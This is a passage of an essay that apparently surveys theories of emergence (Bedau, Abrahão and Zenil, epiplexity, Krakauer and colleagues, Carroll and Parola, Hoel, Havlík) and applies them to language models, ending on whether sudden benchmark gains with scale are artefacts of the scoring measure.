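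Bedau's *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008) answers the charge that weak emergence only reflects our ignorance by locating it in the "mind-independent objective micro-causal structure that exists in nature". In his view, it depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anybody has found them, and not on human frailty. If a new Newton discovered a shortcut for the R pentomino, people would learn that its fate had never been weakly emergent. Bedau also imagines a "Laplacian supercalculator" that never makes mistakes and works many orders of magnitude faster than any human. It would reach generation 1,103 almost instantly, but it would still go through the same 1,103 generations.

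The drawback of this objectivity is that we often can't tell what the definition applies to. A single shortcut is enough to show that a property is not weakly emergent, but showing that it is requires ruling out every possible shortcut, and nobody has done this for the centre column of Rule 30.

The line between simulation and shortcut is also less sharp than the R pentomino suggests. A run of 1,103 generations can't show by itself that the pattern has stopped growing, since growth might resume in generation 1,104. We know it doesn't because still patterns stay as they are and blinkers repeat every two generations, and those are shortcuts of the same kind as the glider's. Bedau accepts that there is a spectrum. At the weaker end he puts properties that one could derive without simulation in principle but not in practice, so calling them emergent again depends on the observer's limits.

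Bedau also concedes that some weak emergence depends only on what we can work out. Suppose that a heap of debris in the Game of Life happens to throw out six evenly spaced gliders. The only explanation is the separate history of each cell. A glider gun, a pattern that fires gliders at regular intervals, might produce an identical stream, but any gun of the same kind would have done so, and the gun would have fired more gliders if something had destroyed the first six. Bedau takes this regularity as evidence of a real structure at the level of guns and gliders. The gap view fits the debris, where "emergent" means only that the result is hard to compute, but it fits the gun less well because a list of cell histories would leave out something true about the system.

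### Limits that come from a theory

Bedau's supercalculator is an observer with ample speed, but Abrahão and Zenil (2021), in *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers*, focus more on the limits of an observer's theory. Their observer is a computing system with a set of axioms, and the act of observing changes both the observer and the thing observed. In what they call observer-dependent emergence, a behaviour is emergent for an observer if the observer's theory is not enough to compute, predict or fully explain it. They prove that whether a behaviour counts as emergent is robust to the choice of programming language, the method of measurement, limited errors in observation and the informational cost of processing, which leaves the theory as the only subjective factor that can decide it.

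They illustrate the role of theory with two observers who differ by one axiom. The first has the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers. The second has the same axioms plus the statement that they never lead to a contradiction. Both observers try to prove that statement. If arithmetic is consistent, the first will search forever, because a theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The second will finish almost at once. More speed or memory would not help the first observer, and the result would be the same for people and computers.

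Abrahão and Zenil then define a stronger category, asymptotically observer-independent emergence. In some systems, the amount of new information that no theory can compress away grows so fast, and without limit, that the behaviour eventually becomes emergent for every observer, whatever theory they use. The emergence is "asymptotic" because a particular observer may predict such a system correctly for a long time, but not indefinitely. Abrahão and Zenil show that at least two mathematical models have this property, one of evolution and one of a network.

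Rule 30 has a different kind of limit. A theory that includes the rule is enough to compute any row, given time. The same holds for a language model with known, fixed parameters. People may still lack a theory that would let them predict what the model will do without running it, but these proofs don't show that such a theory is impossible.

### Structure for an observer with limited time

There may be no shortcut for predicting noise either, but few people would call noise emergent. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* therefore adds a condition to Bedau's definition: the high-level states must also be algorithmically compressible, meaning that a short program can reproduce them. But compressibility in its usual sense ignores how long the program takes to run. The centre column of Rule 30 is compressible because one line of code can generate as much of it as anyone wants, yet it still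 looks like noise to an observer who cannot run the code far enough.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build the time limit into the measure. Their observer has a fixed amount of computing time T and looks for the program P, among those that run within T, that gives the shortest total description of some data X. The length of that description is

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

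Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. The other term is the average number of bits of surprise that remain when the program predicts the data, calculated as for Ana and Ben. The length of the best program for the observer is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures the structure that this observer can extract. The surprise that remains with that program is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures how random the data still look.

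A long series of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that treats all sequences as equally likely predicts the tosses as well as any other. An endless alternation of 0 and 1 has little of either.

The time limit matters most for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random key into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. (A test or observer is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length.) If a 256-bit key produces a million-bit string, the string contains only 256 bits of information for an observer with unlimited time, who can try every key. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any efficient observer, such a string contains almost a million bits of randomness and next to no structure. The result applies to computers as much as to people, and it assumes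 that such generators exist, as modern cryptography does.

They also measured both quantities for cellular automata, by training language-model networks to predict them. Each network received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row that one of three rules would produce 48 steps later:

- Under Rule 15, which behaves periodically, the networks quickly learned to predict well, and both epiplexity and entropy were low.
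- Under Rule 30, they made no progress. Entropy was at its maximum, and there was no epiplexity.
- Under Rule 54, they kept improving as they received more computation, and epiplexity was high.

Each of these rules is a table of eight entries, and the networks worked under the same kind of limit in all three cases, so the difference in what they learned must come from the rules. Crutchfield had already shown a picture of Rule 54 in which filtering out the background reveals several kinds of particle that move and interact, much like the gliders in the Game of Life.

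Finzi and colleagues define emergence by comparing two observers, one of whom has far more computing time than the other. Write S(weak) and S(strong) for the epiplexity of the same prediction task for each of them. A system is "epiplexity-emergent" if, as its size increases,

- for a prediction one step ahead, S(weak) − S(strong) stays bounded;
- for a prediction many steps ahead, S(weak) − S(strong) grows without limit.

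In the Game of Life, both observers can predict the next generation by applying the rule once. To predict a distant generation, the strong observer applies the rule repeatedly, which takes a long time but only a short program. The weak observer doesn't have enough time to do this, so it has to learn about blocks, gliders and guns, how fast they move and what happens when they collide. A program that contains all this is long. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their definition, and they think a proof would be difficult.

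They offer an experiment with Rule 54 instead. Some networks predicted the final row directly, and others worked through the intermediate rows. When computation was scarce, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and epiplexity rose as the networks received more computation. Beyond a certain threshold, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the simple rule. Finzi and colleagues infer that the weaker networks had been learning about particles and collisions. This is plausible, but epiplexity measures how much a network has learned and gives little information about what it has learned. They also consider the drop unusual, and expect that more computation will normally reveal more structure in natural data.

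If this is right, an observer with enough time does not need the concept of a glider. This supports the gap view, since the concept makes up for an observer's limited time. But an observer with limited time can learn about gliders only if the system contains them. Networks with similar limits learned a lot from Rule 54 and nothing from Rule 30.

### A gap between human and machine capacity?

A pocket calculator and the Game of Life both count against reading the gap view as a claim that machines surprise us because their cognitive capacity exceeds ours.

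A calculator multiplies two ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than almost anyone, yet nobody calls its answers emergent. The user can't foresee the digits, so measured in bits they may be as surprising as a series of coin tosses. But the user expects the calculator to show the correct product and knows a method that would give the same digits on paper. A machine can therefore far outperform its observers without surprising them in the sense required to call its behaviour emergent.

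The Game of Life has no cognition, yet people who know its rule perfectly still don't foresee what the R pentomino will do. Conway proved that suitable arrangements of glider guns and other patterns can carry out any computation, but the R pentomino is not one of these arrangements, so this capability doesn't explain the surprise. A gap in cognitive capacity is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for surprise.

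A defender of the gap view can reply that we should compare what the system does with what its observers can derive about it, not its ability at some task with theirs. Arithmetic is a complete theory of what a calculator is supposed to display, so there is little left to explain. For the R pentomino, observers have the rule but no theory that lets them predict the outcome without running it. This version gets both cases right and is closer to the original statement of the gap view. Superior ability can still widen the gap, for example when a machine plays better than the experts trying to anticipate its moves, but the view doesn't depend on it.

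The reply succeeds, but it makes the gap view less about humans in particular. Secret data or a missing axiom would stop any observer. If there is no shortcut for computing the centre column of Rule 30, every mind or machine has to work through the rows. The limits specific to people are their slowness, small working memory and habits of thought, and computers already make up for much of the slowness.

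Computation is hardly an obstacle to learning how a language model with published parameters answers a single prompt, because anyone with suitable hardware can run it. But nobody can run it on every prompt, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten tokens. To know what the model will do on prompts that nobody has tried, people need a shortcut. If one exists and they haven't noticed it, like someone who has never spotted the glider in the Game of Life, better concepts will let them predict the behaviour. If none exists, no observer can predict the behaviour without running the model, and the reason lies in how the machine works. The answer may well differ between behaviours of the same model. For rhyming verse, researchers have already found part of a shortcut, since Claude 3.5 Haiku activates rhyme words in advance, and these help predict how a line will end.

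## What would count as a new property of the machine

Claude 3.5 Haiku activates rhyme words in advance, and these are part of how the model works. Whether planning a rhyme is new depends on the comparison. It is new relative to the network's single units, none of which can do it alone, but not relative to poets, who have done it for centuries. Proponents of the novelty view, which explains emergent behaviour by new properties of the machine, therefore have to specify what those properties are new relative to.

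### New compared with what?

One option is to compare the machine with its own parts. In *Emergence*, a long review, the physicist McKenzie (2025) calls a property emergent if a whole system has it and its individual parts do not. For example, a piece of gold is shiny but a gold atom isn't. McKenzie excludes properties that simply add up, such as mass and volume. This avoids a problem with DragonGod's similar definition, under which weighing more than a kilogram is an emergent property of a brain. But McKenzie's definition still counts nearly everything a neural network does as emergent, since an artificial neuron only adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a number.

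Wei and colleagues judge whether a property is new by comparing a model with smaller models. Physicists can similarly ask how many gold atoms it takes to make something shiny, and McKenzie suggests that parameters, training data or running time could serve as the measure of size in a language model. He also distinguishes new properties from sudden changes. When a liquid boils, its density drops abruptly, but he sees no difference in kind between liquid and gas, because a suitable path of temperatures and pressures leads from one to the other without a jump. Glasses, by contrast, acquire their novel properties gradually. Whether a benchmark score jumps or rises smoothly is therefore poor evidence of whether a model has a new property.

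An ability may also be new compared with the training data. If nobody has written down a particular sum, a model that gets it right has produced something its data did not contain, though it may have learned the method from that data.

The other two comparisons are with human ability and human expectation. Krakauer and colleagues think many abilities of language models probably exceed ours, but only in the way that calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for over a century.

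The same behaviour can be new on one comparison and old on another:

| Compared with … | GPT-3's three-digit addition | ChatGPT's chess moves | Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku | A calculator multiplying ten-digit numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a single part | New | New | New | New |
| a smaller version | New | Unsettled | Unsettled | Depends on the calculator |
| the training data | Probably old, since text contains many sums | Old | Unsettled: poems are in the data, but the planning behind them mostly isn't | There is no training data |
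| human ability | Old | Old | Old | New in speed and reliability |
| human expectation | New to anyone extrapolating from small models | New to many people | New to the researchers, but not to everyone | Old |

Human ability and expectation don't support the novelty view, because either can change while the machine stays the same. Comparing the model with a single one of its parts is too easy a test. The remaining comparisons are with a smaller model and with the training data, and test scores are weak evidence for both. A smaller model may fail only because of poor training, and a correct answer may be memorised from the training data. A better case for novelty would identify something about how the larger model is organised.

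### "More is different"

The best-known slogan for this idea is the title of the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 article, *More Is Different*. McKenzie retells an argument in Anderson's style that a few atoms of the metal niobium are not superconducting, but a bulk sample is. Anderson also pointed to the rigidity of solids. If we push on one surface of a solid, all its atoms move together. He called this an emergent property that the simple laws of physics do not contain, "although it is a consequence of them". So for Anderson, a property could be new even though it followed from the laws.

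According to Krakauer and colleagues, "different" refers to the new variables and rules that describe the large system. We get such variables by coarse-graining, which means replacing many detailed variables with a few summary variables. Temperature, for example, summarises the motion of a vast number of molecules. Most possible summaries are useless for prediction. A good one screens off the details, so that once we know the summary, the details add nothing to the prediction:

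P(next summary | summary now, details now) = P(next summary | summary now).

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, give the Earth's orbit as an example. To predict it, we need the position and momentum of the Earth's centre of mass and of the other bodies in the solar system, but we can ignore the states of the individual particles inside the Earth. We can't ignore just anything, though. Without the momenta, we couldn't predict where the Earth was going.

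In the Game of Life, a summary that gives only the number of live cells isn't enough to predict what happens next. A glider and an R-pentomino both have five live cells, but one generation later the glider still has five and the R-pentomino has six. A glider's position, direction and current shape are enough to predict its whole future if the rest of the grid is empty. The rules of the game determine which summaries work, even though people choose which ones to try.

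In a language model, the details are the parameters and the activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt). If the rhyme word that the model has selected screened off everything else, looking at the remaining activations would not improve a forecast of the line's ending. We know that the selected words help to predict the ending, which is a weaker result.

### Five conditions for emergence

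Krakauer and colleagues say that "emergence" typically applies when at least some of these conditions hold:

1. **Scaling:** adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation, which permits a simpler description. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes a large number of molecules without following each one.
2. **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly or abruptly as some quantity, such as temperature, passes a certain value, and its new organisation needs a new description.
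3. **Compression:** the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. **Novel bases:** the system discovers a small set of building blocks, an internal "alphabet", with which it encodes regularities.
5. **Generalisation:** what the system acquired for one task helps it to solve different ones. Groups of neurons that map physical space in the brain, for instance, also process information that isn't spatial.

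The conditions mostly concern what happens inside a system, and Krakauer and colleagues apply them strictly. They reject "double descent", which others had proposed as a case of emergence, because simple methods of fitting lines and curves to data can behave the same way. In double descent, a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. They are more impressed by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on a convolutional network, a design often used for images. The statistical structure of that network's weights changed in kind at the peak of the error curve, which suggests that the network had reorganised how it did the task.

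Language models raise an extra difficulty because people train them. Krakauer and colleagues use the term "knowledge-out" for systems in which many simple parts follow simple rules and produce complicated structure. A quartz crystal, for example, is piezoelectric, which means it links pressure to voltage. This property comes from the way its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and nobody designed, trained or selected the crystal to have it. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, complicated structure comes from a complicated environment. Training adjusts every parameter of a language model to fit a huge body of text.

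Nobody tunes the atoms in a quartz crystal one by one, so an orderly property of the whole suggests that the atoms share a simple organisation. A language model's good performance might also come from a simple organisation, but it might instead come from an enormous collection of separately fitted pieces. Krakauer and colleagues therefore want evidence about the mechanism as well as the performance. They don't consider a surprising or sudden improvement sufficient, because a program may not work at all until one last control loop is added, and that abrupt success would not be emergent.

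The case for emergence also depends on how much the training text already contains. The more it contains, the weaker the case, since the model could copy the world's regularities piece by piece without forming a simpler picture of them. Krakauer and colleagues consider three possibilities: that language is a nearly complete, compressed description of the world, that it mirrors an inner language of thought, and that it acts as a programming language through which training programs the model. They have no definitive evidence for any of these.

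In the September 2025 version of their paper, Krakauer and colleagues judge the evidence for emergence in language models to be provocative but incomplete. Claims based on sharp gains with scale, or on abilities that nobody trained for, depend on the assumptions that the abilities are new and general, don't rely on memorised data, are absent from simpler models, and could not have been expected from the data and the model's size. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has conclusively verified any of these assumptions. They find internal models of the world more promising, such as the representation of the board in OthelloGPT, a network trained on moves in the game Othello, but they are not certain that even this is emergent.

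They include compression among their five conditions for emergence, but also among the familiar ideas that they think make talk of emergence mostly unnecessary for language models. These two positions are hard to reconcile. Finding that a model compresses its data doesn't count against emergence, and might count in favour of it if the model uses the compressed representation to do the task.

### A definition without surprise or novelty

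Carroll and Parola try to avoid arguments about novelty altogether. They regard "novel" and "unexpected" as matters of individual judgement, and they are wary even of "impossible to derive", because perhaps nobody has derived the thing yet. Their definition involves two theories of the same system. The micro theory has detailed states and a rule E(micro) that says how they change. The macro theory has summary states and its own rule, E(macro). A map Φ turns each detailed state *a* into a summary state. The macro theory emerges from the micro theory if

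Φ(E(micro)(a)) = E(macro)(Φ(a)),

at least approximately and within some range of conditions. In other words, it makes no difference whether we run the details and then summarise, or summarise and then run the summary. For a glider on an empty grid, we can apply the rules of the Game of Life four times and then record its position, or record its position and move it one cell down and one to the right. Both routes give the same answer. The number of live cells fails this test, because no rule for changing the number could be right for both the glider and the R pentomino.

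Carroll and Parola then classify emergence by the kind of map it needs:

- **Featureless emergence** requires only a map of this kind, and the micro theory need not divide the system into parts.
- **Local emergence** builds each large-scale thing from a particular group of small-scale things. It is "direct" if a short formula gives the map, as for the density of a fluid, and "incompressible" if the map is little shorter than a list of cases, as for gliders.
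- **Nonlocal emergence** allows large-scale things that no such group makes up. A treaty between countries, for instance, has no particular location.
- **Augmented emergence** adds ingredients that are missing from the micro theory.

They suggest that incompressible maps tend to go with surprise. If so, part of what people call novelty corresponds to something objective, the length of the map, although there is no general way to compute exactly how far a map can be shortened.

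The definition is objective but broad. A summary with only one value, "the system is in some state", satisfies the equation trivially, so we also have to require that the summary predict something we care about, which makes the definition depend slightly on the observer. The definition also covers a pocket calculator, because we can predict its display from the rules of arithmetic without tracking its electrons. Carroll and Parola argue that such patterns deserve to be called real, because few systems remain predictable after we throw away nearly all the information about them. This is a good reason to call large-scale patterns in a language model real, if researchers find the right summaries. It doesn't settle whether the patterns are new, which the definition deliberately leaves out.

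### Can a summary be more informative than the details?

Hoel (2016) argues in *When the map is better than the territory* that a coarse description of a system can give more information about what causes what than a fully detailed one. He calls this "causal emergence". He measures it using effective information, the average amount by which setting a system to a particular state changes what it does next.

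Suppose that a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves to A, B or C with a probability of 1/3 each. From D, it stays at D. This is a small case of a general example in Hoel's paper, and we can work out its effective information in four steps:

1. Set the system to each of the four states with equal probability, 1/4.
2. Find the overall result. After one move, the system is again in each state with probability 1/4.
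3. Compare the result of each setting with the overall result. Setting the system to A raises the probabilities of A, B and C from 1/4 to 1/3 and rules out D, which gives log₂((1/3)/(1/4)) = 0.415 bits. B and C give the same. Setting it to D raises the probability of D from 1/4 to 1, which gives log₂(1/(1/4)) = 2 bits.
4. Take the average: (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 = 0.81 bits.

If we merge A, B and C into one state, G, the system always stays in whichever state it is in, G or D. If we set it to each state with probability 1/2, each state also follows with an overall probability of 1/2. Setting the system to either state therefore doubles the probability of the state that follows, from 1/2 to 1. That is log₂(1/(1/2)) = 1 bit for each state, so the average is also 1 bit. The coarse figure is 0.19 bits higher than the detailed one. If we add more states like A, B and C, the detailed figure falls towards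 zero, while the coarse figure stays at 1 bit.

Hoel compares this to sending messages over a noisy phone line, where a good code removes the effect of the noise. Merging A, B and C removes the random moves among them. In a later post, *now published my new theory of emergence*, he says that emergence is this added error correction.

The objection is that the gain depends on how often we set the system to each state. In the detailed description, we set it to D a quarter of the time, and in the merged one, half the time. If we keep that share the same, the two descriptions are equally informative:

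| Share of settings that go to D | Four states | A, B and C merged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the bottom row, the other half of the settings is divided equally among A, B and C. The extra 0.19 bits therefore come entirely from choosing D more often, not from merging the states. Hoel defends equal probabilities by analogy with randomised trials, which keep the result from depending on how often a system happens to visit each state. That is a good reason to intervene at random, but it doesn't settle whether to treat four states equally or two. The comparison with codes has a similar gap, because a physical system has no sender to choose which signals to use most often.

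The result also depends on the grouping. If we merge A with B and C with D, each pair leads back to itself with a probability of only 2/3, and the effective information drops to about 0.08 bits. Hoel searches for the grouping with the highest effective information. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of such measures, accepts this as an objective standard but notes that it requires a unique solution. The search is also hard for large systems, as McKenzie's review says, and a language model has billions of parameters.

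Despite these objections, someone who knows that the system is in G learns nothing more about whether it will end up in G or D by finding out which of A, B and C it is in. This screening off follows from how the system moves, whatever settings we choose. The example therefore supports the view that the grouping is real, but it doesn't show that the group has causal powers its members lack.

### Havlík's case for genuine emergence

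Set out step by step, Havlík's argument for the novelty view runs roughly as follows:

1. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic that people understand completely, and no neuron can recognise a cat.
2. A trained network can recognise cats, and this ability is spread across its weights.
3. There is no analytical way to infer the abilities of the whole from the behaviour of each neuron, or the behaviour of each neuron from the abilities of the whole.
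4. The two levels are therefore irreducible to each other.
5. Abilities of a whole that its parts lack, and that are irreducible to the parts, are emergent in the same sense as in physics, chemistry and biology.

The step from 3 to 4 needs the most care. Much of Havlík's evidence concerns how hard prediction is. He writes that a network's complexity makes it "practically impossible to predict" when an ability will appear. He also cites Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing a single weight by about one part in ten billion before training can have the same effect as choosing all the starting weights again at random. He compares this to the weather, where tiny differences grow into large ones.

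But a process can be very hard to predict and still consist only of parts following their rules. In Rule 30, for example, a table with eight entries determines every cell in row one million. The weather is sensitive to small differences, but this gives us no reason to think that anything beyond the air, water, heat and so on is at work. The finding about starting weights concerns training. It helps explain why nobody can say in advance which network will result, but anyone with access can read the finished network's weights. Havlík himself accepts that a trained network with fixed weights is, in theory, deterministic, and always gives the same output for the same input.

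Whether a network's behaviour can be inferred from "the behaviour of each neuron" depends on what that phrase includes. If it leaves out the connections between neurons, nobody can infer what the network will do, just as nobody can infer what a clock will do from a description of its loose gears. Anyone with a computer can calculate the network's response to a given picture if the connections and their strengths are included. People usually can't derive a general statement, such as "this network recognises cats", without trying the network on a lot of pictures. They may simply lack a shortcut, which would not by itself show that the behaviour is irreducible.

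Havlík could defend a more modest version of the claim. He cites Bedau's idea of properties that we can derive only by simulation, and suggests that something similar may hold for networks, whose abilities we may be able to discover only by training them. Those abilities would be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, but they would still be just consequences of the network's structure and training. This version also requires showing that no shortcut could replace the training, which Havlík offers only as a hypothesis.

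He also appeals to physics, where philosophers still debate whether anyone can deduce the laws of heat from the motion of particles. Some argue that the supposed deduction relies on quantities that people can get only from experiments on the larger system. Even if they are right, a neural network is different because every number needed to calculate its output is in the parameter file, the input and the program that runs the network.

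### Does an explanation make emergence go away?

Havlík also replies to people who hope that explaining a network's mechanisms will "demystify" emergence, saying that it was never a mysterious process. His example is a study of grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. The researchers traced how the network's internal pathways changed from random to more structured, and said this provided a mechanistic explanation. Havlík answers that even a more detailed account of parts of the network gives us no satisfactory way to deduce its generalisation from the activity of each neuron.

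His first answer is right. Even if researchers completely explained how a model plans rhymes, the model would still plan them, and it would still differ from a model without that mechanism.

His second answer is much riskier, because it predicts that a certain kind of explanation will never succeed. It also undermines the first, because if emergence consists in our inability to deduce the whole from the parts, a successful deduction would remove it. A supporter of the novelty view would do better to follow Anderson, who held that rigidity was both emergent and a consequence of simple laws. Each mechanism that researchers find would then be evidence for the novelty view, not against it.

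### Strong emergence in a program

Strong emergence would make the novelty view more radical. Defenders of strong emergence usually claim more than Chalmers's definition requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, they hold that the whole has fundamentally new causal powers that its parts lack. This view conflicts with the principle that every basic physical effect has a purely physical cause at the basic level.

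Carroll and Parola explain why such new powers are hard to reconcile with a good theory of a system's parts. The theory predicts what a large collection of the parts will do. If the collection behaves as predicted, its behaviour follows from the theory and no new power is needed to explain it. Otherwise, the theory was wrong or incomplete.

With a human brain, a believer in strong emergence can at least hope that the theory is incomplete, because particles might behave differently inside a brain than in small laboratory experiments. Carroll and Parola see no reason in physics to believe this, but they describe a theory that would allow it by adding an influence that is zero for a few particles and switches on only in certain large arrangements.

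A language model leaves much less room for strong emergence. Its program specifies every multiplication and addition between the prompt and the probabilities for the next token. In principle, somebody could carry out the same steps on paper and compare the results. If a strongly emergent ability changed the output, the machine's numbers would differ from the ones on paper at some step, and engineers would look for a fault in the hardware. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* makes the same point about simulated flocks, which are not strongly emergent because they result from interactions inside the simulation.

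The random choice of tokens doesn't change this. Developers add it deliberately, and anyone who knows the random numbers can repeat the calculation. Havlík also mentions that different hardware may round numbers slightly differently. These differences can alter the text a model produces, but they arise in individual steps of arithmetic, and a complete description of those steps would include them.

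This argument doesn't rule out a strongly emergent property that has no effect on the output. Consciousness, the only clear case of strong emergence that Chalmers accepts, might be like this if a language model had it. Checking the model's computations could then neither confirm nor rule it out. But such a property couldn't explain why a model adds correctly or plans a rhyme.

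## Sudden gains with scale and the choice of measure

The first evidence for new abilities in larger models came not from their internal arithmetic but from charts of their benchmark scores.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports arithmetic tests on GPT-3 models of several sizes. The largest model got all the two-digit additions right, and the paper describes a "significant jump" in arithmetic from the next largest. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) uses the three-digit addition scores given earlier, which rise from 1% to 80%, as an example of an ability that appears abruptly.

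Ganguli and colleagues gave two other examples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at the full 280 billion. Google's models wrote programs that solved the given problem 6% of the time at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. They saw no conflict between these jumps and the smooth fall in loss. A single task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so its score can move quickly while the average loss over all text barely changes. They compared this to daily weather, which is less predictable than a seasonal average.

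Later in 2022, Wei and colleagues collected such cases from earlier papers and from BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Their catalogue gives the size at which each ability first appeared:

| Ability | Model | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding eight-digit numbers better by writing out the working | LaMDA | 40 million |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
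| Judging which of its own answers are true, better than by older methods | A model from Anthropic | 52 billion |
| Solving mathematical word problems better by reasoning in steps | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Answering truthfully on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling apart two senses of a word (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion |

These sizes are not fixed, and the size needed for addition has since fallen a long way. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition, without special training in arithmetic.

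### How steady progress can look like a jump

Wei and colleagues also suspected that the scoring partly caused the jumps. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right, so a model can improve at every step of a calculation and still score nothing. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were near chance. Wei and colleagues considered the scoring explanation incomplete, because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only had to choose between options.

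In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into a mathematical model. It has three steps:

1. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for example as loss(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative.
2. Since the loss on a token is −log p, the probability of getting one token right is p = exp(−loss(N)), which also changes smoothly.
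3. If the answer has L tokens and the test accepts only a perfect answer, the model has to get every token right. If the tokens are independent, the probability of this is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L.

For an answer of five tokens, this gives:

| Probability that one token is right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Probability that the whole answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
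| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.77 |

From the top row to the bottom, the probability of getting one token right nearly doubles, but the probability of a perfect answer rises about 25 times. The number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls linearly as p rises. This number is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues call the token edit distance, the number of tokens somebody would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

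Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the tokens are not really independent, so the formula p^L is a rough guide. If a model's mistakes tend to fall in the same answers, it gets more perfect answers than p^L predicts. In the extreme case, where it gets either every token in an answer right or every token wrong, its score for whole answers is p, whatever their length.

The formula works surprisingly well for the original addition scores. Suppose a forecaster knew only that GPT-3 scored 1% at 6 billion parameters and 8% at 13 billion. A straight line through these two points, on a chart with a logarithmic axis for size, reaches about 32% at 175 billion. The formula implies instead that minus the logarithm of the score should follow a power law. This quantity is 4.6 and 2.5 for the two smaller models, and a power law through those values falls to about 0.34 at 175 billion, or a score of 71%. The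 actual score was 80%. But this calculation is made in hindsight, and it is sensitive to the smallest score. If that had been 2%, the prediction would have been only 56%.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first re-scored answers from the GPT-3 family. They had the four sizes then available to the public, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, the share of perfect answers stayed low and then jumped as the models grew. The token edit distance for the same answers improved smoothly.

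The researchers also tested the models on more questions. A model with a 1 in 4 chance of getting each token right would produce a perfect five-token answer about once in 1,000 attempts, so it would probably score zero on a 100-question test and appear to have no ability. With more questions, every model in the family scored above chance, even when only perfect answers counted. Scores also fell as answers got longer, roughly as predicted by p^L, where p is the chance of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens in the answer.

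For their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed BIG-Bench for jumps, using a score that the benchmark's creators had proposed. The score divides the total change across model sizes by a typical step from one size to the next. Results of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 give 40/10 = 4, while results of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 50 give 40/1 = 40. Of the 39 preferred measures in BIG-Bench, at most 5 showed possible jumps. In a separate list that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, two measures accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One awards a point only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability.

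This concentration is suggestive, but we also need to know how often testers used each measure. If testers scored most tasks with only those two, most of the jumps would occur under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways. They also re-scored tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped under multiple-choice grading. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

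Some jumps may also occur by chance, because there are so many combinations of task, measure and model family to check. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures per task and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million. Their figures multiply to about 88,000, which is still enough for some to show a jump by chance.

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose in networks that process images, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and their error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Another set classified handwritten characters, and showed a similar jump when a network earned a point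 only for getting several characters right in a row.

The tests show that the choice of measure can create a jump and that it probably did so for GPT-3's arithmetic, but not that it created every reported jump. The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only "some previously claimed" ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford HAI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

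### A threshold that remains

The simplest version of the explanation has trouble with multiple-choice questions, because the answer may be a single letter, in which case p^L equals p. But a different effect can produce a jump. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.24 and a wrong one 0.26, it scores zero. A slightly better model with the two probabilities reversed scores one. If many questions switch from wrong to right at about the same model size, the total score jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises gradually until it passes a cutoff and the reported result switches from 0 to 1.

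If this explains the jumps in multiple-choice scores, they should disappear when researchers measure the probabilities of the answers instead of the model's choices. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found two exams where the jumps remained. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then compared the models' scores on 12 benchmarks with their pre-training loss rather than their size.

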